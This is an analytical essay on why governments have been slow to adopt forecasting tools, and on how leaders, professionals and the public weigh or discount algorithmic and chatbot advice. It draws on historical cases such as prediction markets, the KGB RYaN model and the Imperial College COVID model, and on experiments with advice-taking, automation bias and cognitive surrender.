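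Sixty percent of the interviewees wanted to go further and require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Some of the others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. The civilian agencies that adopted programme budgeting on President Johnson's orders had treated it in much the same way.

### How far to trust the percentages

These percentages are less precise than they look. Samotin and colleagues found their interviewees mainly through earlier forecasting projects and academic contacts, and some interviewees suggested others. All 25 already knew about the market or the tournament, so the sample leaves out typical analysts who had heard of neither. Those analysts could hardly have explained why they didn't use either one, but their answers would still have been evidence about awareness.

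The coding was also permissive. An answer counted toward an obstacle if any author thought it was related, so a passing remark could count as much as a main complaint. On average, an interviewee's answers counted toward 1.8 of the five obstacles.

The wording of the interviewers' key question matters more. They asked how to make sure that new forecasting projects get past the research stage and become permanent, which invites people to propose remedies even if they haven't worked out why earlier projects failed. "Find a senior sponsor" is sensible advice for almost any government project, but the study counted it as evidence that decision-makers had lacked interest. The study is good evidence that informed people thought sponsorship and incentives mattered a great deal, but weaker evidence that these mattered seven times as much as opacity.

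### Why opacity ranked so low

Opacity ranked low partly because most officials never saw a forecast. Officials need to know how the crowd arrived at a forecast only once they consider acting on it. Samotin and colleagues similarly note that wider use might have led people to form stronger views about how to make the forecasts easier to interpret.

The figure is also lower because of how the study sorted the answers. One interviewee said that users struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which the two systems did not collect systematically. The study presents this complaint about opacity as an example of lack of interest.

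When interviewers asked directly what information should accompany a crowd forecast, most people wanted an explanation of the method. Others wanted to know who the forecasters were or how accurate their past forecasts were. Ciocca and colleagues almost certainly used the same interviews, since Horowitz worked on both papers and some of the quotations match, but they draw a different lesson. They write that senior officials are less likely to trust a crowd's forecast if they do not know the reasons behind it, and they compare this with distrust of AI.

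The two readings are compatible if opacity has little effect on whether an official tries a system but a larger effect on whether she lets it change a decision. The same could happen with AI advisors. Unlike the prediction market, a chatbot can give reasons for its advice whenever someone asks, but a minister would still have to judge whether those reasons were any good.

### The platforms that followed

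The US government tried again soon after the market closed. In 2022, a University of Maryland laboratory launched a public forecasting platform called INFER for the National Intelligence Council, and planned two more for officials. The people Ciocca and colleagues interviewed gave, on average, a 74% chance that the government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years.

INFER grew out of a project at Georgetown University, and in 2024 it moved again, to RAND. In 2025, RAND still hoped to make it the world's leading source of crowd forecasts on policy, but the platform has since closed. According to RAND's online archive, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on it, about as many forecasts as the classified market had gathered. The closure of one platform does not settle the interviewees' prediction, because the ten years run until about 2032. But the project had three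 hosts in a few years, which suggests that finding a permanent owner was still a problem after the classified market ended.

The British government has had more success in getting people to take part. In April 2020 it opened a platform called Cosmic Bazaar, where officials forecast, for example, whether China will invade Taiwan by a certain date, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). A year later, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made forecasts on it. It had 2,000 forecasters by 2023, when it and INFER began to share some questions (INFER, 2023).

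Ciocca and colleagues present Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States. But their evidence is about participation, and the American market also had thousands of participants. The numbers of forecasters and forecasts don't show whether a British minister has ever changed a decision because of a forecast.

More recently, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommended that the American agencies fit forecasting into methods analysts already use, such as scenario planning, rather than replace those methods. This should provoke less resistance from analysts with reputations to protect. It also leaves them free to ignore a forecast they dislike, unless a superior asks to see it.

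### Fifty-one years to define "likely"

The agencies were slow to adopt even a reform that needed no software. In 1951 Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, found that his colleagues disagreed about what their own report meant by a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia. When he asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

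In 1964, Kent proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" would mean about 93%, give or take six. Some colleagues disliked the idea. When one complained that odds would make the CIA sound like a bookmaker, Kent replied that he would "rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet", as Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues recount in *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (2021).

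In 1961, vague wording hid military advisers' doubts from President Kennedy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a 30% chance of success, but the report Kennedy received gave it "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. If he had seen the number, he might still have gone ahead for other reasons, but he would have known what his advisers thought.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons, Congress passed a law that led to common analytic standards for the agencies in 2007. Those standards still did not mention probabilities. They did not attach a numerical range to each phrase for likelihood until a new edition in 2015, 51 years after Kent's proposal. A shock can create pressure for reform without determining which reform the agencies choose, so rapid adoption of a particular method may not follow.

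The new ranges are also wide. "Likely" now means anything from 55% to 80%, a span of 25 points, compared with 24 for Kent's "probable". A minister who would withdraw her embassy's staff at 60% can't tell from the word "likely" whether the danger has passed her threshold. Most of the people Ciocca and colleagues interviewed said they would prefer percentages. A person can prefer numbers to words and still not care about the particular question being forecast, so this need not contradict the finding that decision-makers take little interest in percentages.

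Kent's proposal would have cost almost nothing. It required no secure network or new staff, and anyone could understand it in a minute. The argument that senior decision-makers would quickly come to rely on AI advice rests partly on how cheap and easy a chatbot is to try. The history of probability words suggests that ease is not enough when a change leaves the people who must make it more open to criticism. An analyst who writes "70%" is easier to prove wrong than one who writes "a serious possibility".

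### The KGB's computer model

Soviet leaders were much more willing to use a number. In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Much of what the public knows about the computer model behind it comes from a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released the report in 2015 with some passages still secret.

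According to the board, the model combined about 40,000 weighted factors, chosen because similar military, economic and political factors had been decisive in the Second World War. Its output was Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet experts considered the country safe from attack at 60% and dangerously weak below 40%. The model's estimate had fallen to 45% by 1984. The Politburo, the small group that ruled the Soviet Union, reportedly received monthly reports based on the model.

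No one could have checked whether the thresholds were right, because events don't prove a figure like "45% of American power" true or false, as they do a forecast of a coup within a year. If the KGB had given steel production twice the weight it deserved, the figure would have been wrong every month, and nothing that happened in those years would have exposed the error.

The model probably supported a fear that Soviet leaders already had. Andropov's generation remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, and in 1979 NATO had decided to put missiles in Western Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Leaders confident of peace would have had little reason to build such a model. There is no public evidence that its output led them to give any particular military order, and they did not attack when its score neared the level they considered dangerous.

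The search for warning signs could also add to the fear. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described instructions to watch for signs such as lights on late in government buildings. He said that officers reported such signs because Moscow had asked for them, even when the officers did not find them alarming. Moscow could then take the reports as confirmation.

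In November 1983, some Soviet forces went on higher alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The American board concluded that the Soviet fear had been genuine and the danger serious, which would mean that the Soviet Union was regularly consulting an untested model at one of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War. Some historians, including Simon Miles, doubt that Soviet leaders really expected an attack. If these historians are right, the model influenced the leaders even less than the monthly reports suggest.

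### The Imperial College model

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published projections of the COVID-19 epidemic from a model it had first built for influenza. The group projected that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and protecting the old would roughly halve the deaths, but patients would still need about eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. The group recommended much stricter measures to stop the epidemic from growing. The same day, Boris Johnson, the prime minister, asked people to avoid all non-essential contact, and a week later he ordered a lockdown.

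The government had begun to change course before the report came out, although the dates make the report look decisive. Ferguson sat on the government's scientific advisory committee, which had been seeing work by his group and other modellers for weeks. Over the weekend of 14–15 March, Johnson's aides warned him that the existing plan would overwhelm the hospitals. Italy had already locked down, and pictures of its crowded wards were on television.

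Modelling in general did more than support a decision ministers would have made anyway. The earlier plan had been to slow the epidemic without stopping it, and estimates of the demand for hospital beds were a large part of the case against it. The published report probably made the change of plan faster and easier to defend. The record of what Johnson intended to do before he saw any projection is too unclear to support a stronger conclusion, as it is for most leaders.

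The model was opaque in one way and transparent in another. Ferguson described the original program as thousands of lines of undocumented code that he had written more than 13 years earlier, and his group released a tidied version only weeks after the lockdown. No minister could have inspected it. But the report stated its main assumptions, and anyone could check the most alarming figure approximately by hand:

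65 million people × 81% infected × 0.9% of those infected dying ≈ 470,000 deaths

This is close to the model's figure, which also accounted for people's ages. An official could therefore see why the number was so large and ask an independent expert whether 0.9% was reasonable. It was harder for her to check the predicted effects of closing schools or keeping people at home, because these depended on guesses about how people would behave.

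The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that people wouldn't change their behaviour. They did, so it can't be tested against events. An independent researcher later reproduced the report's results from the released code, which shows that the calculation was repeatable, though the assumptions could still have been wrong. Ministers had good grounds for taking the danger to hospitals seriously, because separate models and the news from Italy also indicated it. They had much weaker grounds for relying on the model to choose between particular restrictions.

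### What made the difference

| | Time before leaders received it regularly | Who wanted it | Tests of its accuracy beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | Never, in ten years | No senior champion | Years of scores, but a disputed comparison with reports |
| ACE's prediction polls | Never | No senior champion | A four-year tournament |
| Numerical ranges for probability words | 51 years | The office coordinating the agencies | None needed |
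| KGB model | A few years at most | The KGB's leadership | None that could have shown it was wrong |
| Imperial College model | Weeks | The government's scientific advisers | None for the new disease |

The two models that spread quickly each addressed a danger that already worried the leader. Each also compared a number with a limit, which made it clear when to act. The limit was the number of hospital beds for the British government and 40% for the KGB. Officials who see a prediction market put the chance of a North Korean test at 60% still have to work out what to do. The market's administrators could have asked officials in advance what probability would change their plans, which might have made the forecasts seem less remote.

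Both models also came from people the leaders already consulted. Members of Ferguson's group were already among the government's experts on epidemics, so the group did not have to displace them. Andropov ran the organisation that built the Soviet model, and in November 1982 he became the country's leader. The American market, by contrast, had to overcome resistance from analysts and managers who stood to lose influence if it succeeded.

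None of these advantages makes the advice good. The tool with the best test results had the least effect on its government's reports, while results from the model that nobody could test went to the Politburo every month. These few cases don't show that bad tools spread faster, especially since dramatic cases are easier to remember. But fast adoption is poor evidence of quality. A leader may take up an AI advisor within days because its answer matches what she already fears, and that is when she has the most reason to ask someone with a different view to check it.

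## Whether experienced decision-makers discount machine advice

Most officials who ignored the American prediction market never saw its forecasts, so the market's history is poor evidence of how much weight they would have given the forecasts. Experiments on advice-taking test this more directly. In the best-known experiment with national security professionals, participants discounted advice from every source and did not single out machines. In more recent experiments, people who consulted a chatbot usually followed it, even when it was wrong. Hardly any of the participants held high office, which limits how far either result applies to leaders.

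### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice and changed only its stated source. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Some were then told that an algorithm had estimated it at 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight, and the rest were told that the estimate came from a group of earlier participants. Everyone then guessed again. People who thought the figure came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for the others. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm had averaged the earlier participants' guesses.

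The preference for the algorithm also appeared in tasks where many people would expect a computer to do badly:

| Task | Participants | Weight on an algorithm's advice | Weight on people's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The same task with a university's volunteers | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how attractive one stranger would find another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

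Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a society for the study of judgment, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight than advice from other people, but the opposite happened. Their mistake is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of confident predictions that ministers will reject a machine's advice.

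People gave the algorithm too little weight even when they preferred it to human advice. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm had used 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one of those people. They gave the algorithm's figure a weight of 0.34, although they would have done best to adopt it outright, a weight of 1.

### How national security professionals responded

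Logg and colleagues then compared 301 people from an online labour market with 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. Both groups guessed the weight of the person in the photograph and forecast three events, answering each question once before seeing advice and once after. The advice on the events was the average forecast from a public forecasting tournament, but some participants read only that it came from an algorithm.

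| Question | Advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | No, it delivered 76,230 | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| Will the United Kingdom formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, on 29 March | 0.42 |

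The online participants again gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice with either label, less than the 30% typical of earlier experiments. The groups differed in overall weight by 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a psychology experiment. They were about equally accurate with human advice, but the online participants were more accurate with the algorithm's advice, which Logg and colleagues attribute to the professionals' refusal to use it.

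The evidence that professionals take less advice is stronger than the evidence that they don't share other people's preference for algorithms. Chance alone would produce a difference in preference as large as the one observed in about 2.5% of experiments. For the difference in accuracy, the figure is about 4%. Both are below the usual 5% threshold, but not by much.

The accuracy result also depends on only three events. The advice scored 0.68 on average, worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% every time. If Tesla had delivered another 3,771 cars, the advice on that question would have scored 1.28 instead of 0.08, and ignoring it would have looked like the better choice.

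The advice came with a one-line label, and participants could not ask how the algorithm worked or argue with it. A professional has good reason to give little weight to an algorithm that nobody describes, and might respond very differently to a chatbot that defended its forecast for ten minutes. The groups also differed in more than experience. The professionals were seven years older on average, 67 of the 70 were men, and they had volunteered in response to an email. They rated how often they made forecasts at work at an average of only 3.7 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day).

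In a study cited by Logg and colleagues, experienced attorneys likewise gave advice less weight than law students did when estimating a verdict. This makes a general reluctance to take advice a more likely explanation than a particular distrust of machines.

### When more weight on advice helps

Discounting advice is a mistake only if the advice is good enough. Suppose the foreign minister puts the chance that rebels will reach the capital at 30%, and her AI advisor puts it at 70%. Her Brier score depends on how far she moves and on what the rebels do:

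| Weight on advice | Her revised forecast | Score if the rebels reach the capital | Score if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 34% | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |

If the rebels arrive, she does better with a weight of 0.5 than with a weight of 0.1. If they stop short, she does worse. To see which weight is better on average, let q be the true chance that the rebels arrive. A weight of 0.5 gives the lower average score when

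0.87q + 0.23(1 − q) > 0.50

which is true when q is above 0.42. The best weight of all is the one that brings her forecast to q. If q is 0.6, she should give the advice a weight of 0.75, and if q is 0.3, she should ignore it.

A professional can't observe q, and one outcome is a poor guide to it, as the question about cyber sanctions illustrates. If she had started at 40% and ignored the advice, which was 12%, she would have scored 0.72. If she had moved halfway, to 26%, she would have scored a worse 1.10. Ignoring the advice would have improved her score without making her a better forecaster than the crowd.

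### After people see a machine err

The best-known evidence that people reject machine advice comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). As Logg and colleagues describe the experiments, participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and either their own or another participant's. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average than a person. They were more forgiving of human mistakes. People who had not seen any results chose the algorithm at least as often as the human estimates.

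Logg and colleagues reused the materials from one of these experiments, in which people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, without showing anyone the algorithm's past results. Participants chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's 88% of the time, and over their own 66% of the time. The two sets of findings are compatible because people tend to start out in favour of an algorithm, though less so when it competes with their own judgment, and lose confidence when they see it fail.

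Any leader who used an AI advisor for long would see it get something wrong, however good it was. Suppose an advisor is perfectly calibrated, so that events it puts at 80% happen 80% of the time, and it makes ten unrelated forecasts of 80%. The chance that at least one of the ten events does not happen is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A minister might abandon the system after a single miss, although she would keep an aide with the same record.

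This is the strongest evidence for a handicap that applies only to machines, and it would slow adoption after a leader first tries the system, not before. But Logg and colleagues also cite a 1999 study in which participants still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it err.

### How reliance varies with knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a simple military task. Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised five times with feedback and then did ten real rounds. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Participants were told that the advisor was either extensively tested and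 trained or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. That figure understates their reliance, because it includes rounds where the recommendation matched their first answer. If half the recommendations were correct, half would have matched, and they could have followed up to 46% of those that differed from their first answer.

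People's reliance on the AI rose and then fell as their background in AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn measured background with an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after the AI's recommendation. The chance peaked at 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that complete novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge overestimate it, and people who know a lot see both its uses and its limits.

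The fall from 25% to 16% is weak evidence for the last part of that explanation, because a person who never changed her answer would have a rate of zero and would waste all the good advice. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. The more background they had, the more accurately they used the AI's recommendations, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%. Also, only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants were at the top of the scale, with full marks on the two quiz questions about AI.

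AI company executives would be near the top of this scale, while political leaders are probably spread across it. The riskiest position could be in the middle, such as that of a minister who has used a chatbot for a few months and been impressed.

People also changed their answers more often for the human analyst than for the AI when the advisor was described as well tested, and more often for the AI when the advisor was described as unfinished. The first case is closer to the situation of a head of government, who compares an AI system with experienced staff. The description of the AI's testing had little effect on people who distrusted AI in general, so good test results might not persuade leaders who share that distrust.

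Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the people who identify aircraft, because relatively junior personnel do that work, not elites in the White House. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it also means the task is very different from strategic advice.

### Cadets and serving officers

Armed forces have made fatal errors both by rejecting machine advice and by relying on it too much. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. Horowitz and Kahn recount that two accidents with Patriot missiles killed three people in 2003, partly because a system misidentified aircraft and military practice was to leave it on its automatic settings.

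Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 to find out which error future officers are more prone to. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They had thought cadets might be more prone to automation bias, because fast-moving battles encourage officers to delegate, or less prone, because West Point teaches them about AI. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's.

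Training may be the reason, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The public also took the survey at least 22 months before the cadets did, and chatbots became much more common in between, so some of the difference may be due to timing. All the cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets had also never commanded a unit in war, and identifying aircraft is very different from deciding whether to start a war.

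Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied people much closer to command. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions that differ in several features at once, so the researcher can estimate each feature's effect. The officers' trust in AI for strategic deliberations depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. This suggests that their attitude to machines was not fixed, and that a system's design and the way people supervise it could change it.

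However, the officers were stating how far they would trust a system in principle. None of them had to give up a first judgment because an AI disagreed with it. They also answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when few could have had much experience asking a chatbot for advice.

A study whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, found strong aversion to algorithms' recommendations in warfare, especially where an attack could do a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate them more thoughtfully. This is evidence against the idea that people will always trust military AI too much. But a person who rejects a recommendation to strike near a school may not doubt the system's accuracy, and may simply give more weight to the children's lives than the system did. In that case, relying more on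 the system's advice would make her decision worse by her own standards.

### Whether power makes people ignore advice

Unlike the professionals in Logg's experiment, leaders have power over other people, and power seems to reduce advice-taking on its own. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies. In one, the more power working professionals said they had, the less readily they took advice, according to their co-workers. In two others, the researchers gave some participants a sense of power. Those participants were more confident in their first estimates and changed them less after receiving advice. In the last study, they also ended up less accurate.

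Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, found that power also made people distinguish less between experts' and novices' advice. Participants who felt little power, or a neutral amount, gave the experts' advice more weight. Those who felt powerful discounted both, partly because they felt they were competing with their advisors. When the researchers encouraged powerful participants to feel cooperative, they too gave the experts' advice more weight.

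A leader who behaved like these participants would struggle to benefit from a better AI advisor, because she would discount an excellent one as heavily as a poor one. But all the advisors in the two papers were human. If competition for status is part of why powerful people discount advice, they might find it easier to accept a correction from a chatbot, which cannot take their jobs or tell colleagues that they were wrong. Neither paper tests that idea.

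Feeling powerful for half an hour in a laboratory also differs from governing for years. McNamara's eagerness for his analysts' advice suggests that powerful people may discount advice less when they think it serves their own purposes.

### Following a chatbot that is wrong

In most of the experiments above, the advice was a number or a short recommendation. Chatbots give reasons in fluent prose, and people seem much more willing to follow their advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They looked for it in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total.

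The participants worked on puzzles that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A chatbot appeared beside each puzzle, and participants could use or ignore it. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, and to explain each answer briefly.

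In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. They were also more confident than people without a chatbot (77 versus 65 out of 100), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

| Share of puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
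|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all participants | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| With a 30-second limit, regular users of the chatbot | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| With payment and instant feedback, regular users | 64% | 85% | 41% |

(In the last two rows, the first figure comes from one puzzle that every participant in that condition solved alone.)

The figure of 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because participants did not record an answer before consulting it and many would have given the same tempting wrong answer without help. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure, though it includes puzzles on which nobody opened the chatbot. The experiments also did not offer anyone a human advisor, so they do not show that people would follow a machine more readily than a confident colleague.

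The second experiment is relevant to the forecast that decision-makers would rush to AI advice in a crisis. With a 30-second limit, people solved fewer puzzles but did not consult the chatbot more. They used it on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% without a limit. Typing a question used up some of the 30 seconds, so a minister with an afternoon to decide might behave differently.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them at once whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the other participants. That is a large improvement, but they still followed most of the wrong answers. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which helped. This matters for leaders, who have strong reasons to get decisions right but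 seldom learn the result immediately.

In the first experiment, people who did better on an intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, but in the second, test scores did not predict whether people followed its advice. In both experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice.

According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw described the experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". Each puzzle has one correct answer that a participant can work out and be sure of, so cognitive surrender is less excusable there than on a strategic question, where a leader cannot prove the chatbot wrong by calculation.

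Executives have taken part in one similar experiment. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Half then discussed the question with colleagues, and half consulted ChatGPT. Everyone could then revise their forecast. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic, and its revised forecasts were less accurate than the discussion group's.

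Everyone in that experiment forecast the same share price, so in a sense it tested only one event. If Nvidia's shares had soared, the more optimistic group might have been more accurate. But there is separate evidence that the optimism was not due to chance. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extrapolate recent trends too far when they forecast short-term returns, even though the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The models were also too optimistic overall, and their confidence intervals were too narrow. An executive who gave such forecasts more weight would have made her own forecasts worse.

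### Applying the results to leaders

The professionals who discounted advice had to commit to an estimate before they saw any, whereas the puzzle-solvers who followed it could open the chatbot before forming a view. A leader may be in either position, depending on the question. A minister who has dealt with a neighbouring country for twenty years will probably give little weight to a chatbot's opinion of its president. But if she has to decide the same evening on an unfamiliar technical question, such as how to respond to a failure in the banking system's software, she may simply adopt the chatbot's answer. Leaders may therefore come to rely on AI advice first on the questions where they are least able to judge it.

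Discounting also need not stop leaders from consulting an AI system. A leader who gives her human aides' advice a weight of 0.2 still relies on them routinely, and an AI system given the same weight would be an ordinary advisor. Like theirs, its advice would change her decision only when she was already close to her threshold for action.

If an aide passes on the AI's advice as his own view, the minister discounts advice that he has already discounted. Suppose the minister and the aide both put the chance that the rebels will arrive at 30%, and the AI puts it at 70%. The aide gives the AI a weight of 0.5 and moves to 50%. The minister gives the aide a weight of 0.2 and moves to 34%. The AI's effective weight on her forecast is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. If three such aides have asked the same system, all three will tell her 50%. She may then take their agreement as independent confirmation and move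 much further than she would for one of them.

The participants also had little at stake. The professionals in Logg's experiment were competing for tickets in an iPad raffle, and none had to explain to a parliament or a board why they had followed or ignored an algorithm.

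## Whether accountability deters leaders from AI advice

Leaders have to answer for their decisions to voters, superior officers or a board. This may keep them from relying on AI advice, for the following reasons:

1. Leaders must justify their decisions in terms that other people accept.
2. "The machine advised it" is not such a justification.
3. Leaders avoid decisions that they can't justify.
4. They will therefore ignore an AI advisor, or hide the fact that they followed it.

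The argument describes some leaders' position today. But the same fear of blame could later push them to follow AI advice too readily.

### How blame affects the choice

Suppose the foreign minister and her AI advisor disagree about whether to withdraw her embassy's staff, and she wants only to minimise the blame she can expect. She follows the AI if:

AI's error rate × blame for a followed error < her error rate × blame for an error made against the advice

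Suppose a leader wants to minimize the blame she can expect, and she is wrong 30% of the time while the AI is wrong 20% of the time. She follows the AI unless a mistake made on its advice would bring her more than 1.5 times (0.3 / 0.2) the blame of a mistake made on her own judgment. If the AI is wrong only 10% of the time, that threshold rises to three times.

The blame for each mistake depends on what people regard as normal. The blame figures in this table are invented, and the minister's own error rate is 30% throughout.

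| How people see AI advice | Blame for a followed error | Blame for an error against the advice | She follows an AI with an error rate below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange | 10 | 5 | 15% |
| An ordinary option | 8 | 8 | 30% |
| Standard practice | 4 | 10 | 75% |

When people find AI advice strange, an accountable leader ignores an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, even though she is wrong 30% of the time without it. When AI advice is an ordinary option, she follows it if it is more accurate than she is and ignores it otherwise. Once it is standard practice, she follows an AI that is wrong 70% of the time. Accountability would therefore first delay adoption and then cause over-reliance, even if her fear of blame did not grow.

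The figure of 1.5 is slightly too low for a choice between two options. When the minister and the AI disagree about withdrawing the staff, one of them must be right. If their mistakes are independent, the AI alone is wrong in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of all cases, and she alone is wrong in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. In the remaining cases they agree, so following the AI changes nothing. She would therefore follow the AI unless a mistake made on its advice brought more than 24 / 14, or about 1.7, times the blame of a mistake made on her own judgment.

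### Justifying a decision without mentioning the machine

Leaders need reasons that persuade others, partly because others carry out their decisions. In *AI as strategist*, Gans uses an economic model to examine what an AI much more capable than today's would need to set a firm's strategy. A strategy creates value by being right and by coordinating everyone's work, so an AI that finds the right choice but can't persuade the managers loses much of its advantage. In his model, formal authority can make up for a lack of credibility. A founder who controls her company's votes could therefore act on AI advice that her directors doubt, while a minister in a fragile coalition could not.

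But a leader can often use an AI's advice without citing it. Suppose the AI points out that the rebels have taken the last bridge before the capital and that the airport will close once shelling starts. The minister can check both claims and give them to parliament as her own reasons. She has a problem only when she can't explain the reasons for the advice, as with an 80% forecast given without reasons or a strategy that nobody can explain. Her only defence is then the system's track record, which works only if parliament accepts that record. She would have a similar problem with a human adviser whose only argument was that he was usually right.

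The model also assumes that people can recognise an error. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue in *Integrators at War* that it is nearly impossible to recognise a mistaken decision to start a war, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Their example is a pre-emptive strike based on an AI's interpretation of enemy troop movements. The enemy might not have attacked even without the strike.

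People often blame leaders for bad outcomes, whether or not the decision was a mistake. If the minister keeps her staff in place and the rebels seize them, she will be in trouble even if the risk was only 5%. Like the leader deciding whether to fund an unproven vaccine, she may therefore refuse a sensible gamble, even if an accurate AI recommends it.

### How much the public blames leaders who follow AI

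Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, measured something close to the two kinds of blame in the model. They told Americans about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others, the judge followed a recommendation of probation or rejected a recommendation of prison, which came from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

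In the first study, which pooled two samples totalling 2,765 people, respondents blamed a judge who followed the algorithm 0.09 more than one who decided alone, and a judge who overruled it 0.06 more. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when the judge had followed it, but this did not reduce the judge's blame. Advice from a probation officer protected the judge from blame no better than the algorithm's did.

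These results imply a blame ratio close to 1. If respondents gave the judge who decided alone a score of 0.50, for example, the ratio would be 0.59 / 0.56, or about 1.05. It would reach 1.5 only if they had not blamed that judge at all. A judge who wants to minimise blame should therefore follow an algorithm that is even slightly more accurate than he is. The differences were small, they did not affect whether respondents would vote for the judge, and they were not statistically significant in a later sample of 1,423 people.

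The study is evidence against the claim that the public heavily punishes officials for taking a machine's advice. It is also evidence against Carl Shulman's hope that such advice would shield them from blame, though he was writing about advisors that the public already trusted. In the later sample, people with the most trust in experts put about 33% more blame on a judge who overruled the algorithm than people with the least trust did. So the ratio may depend on whose opinion a leader cares about.

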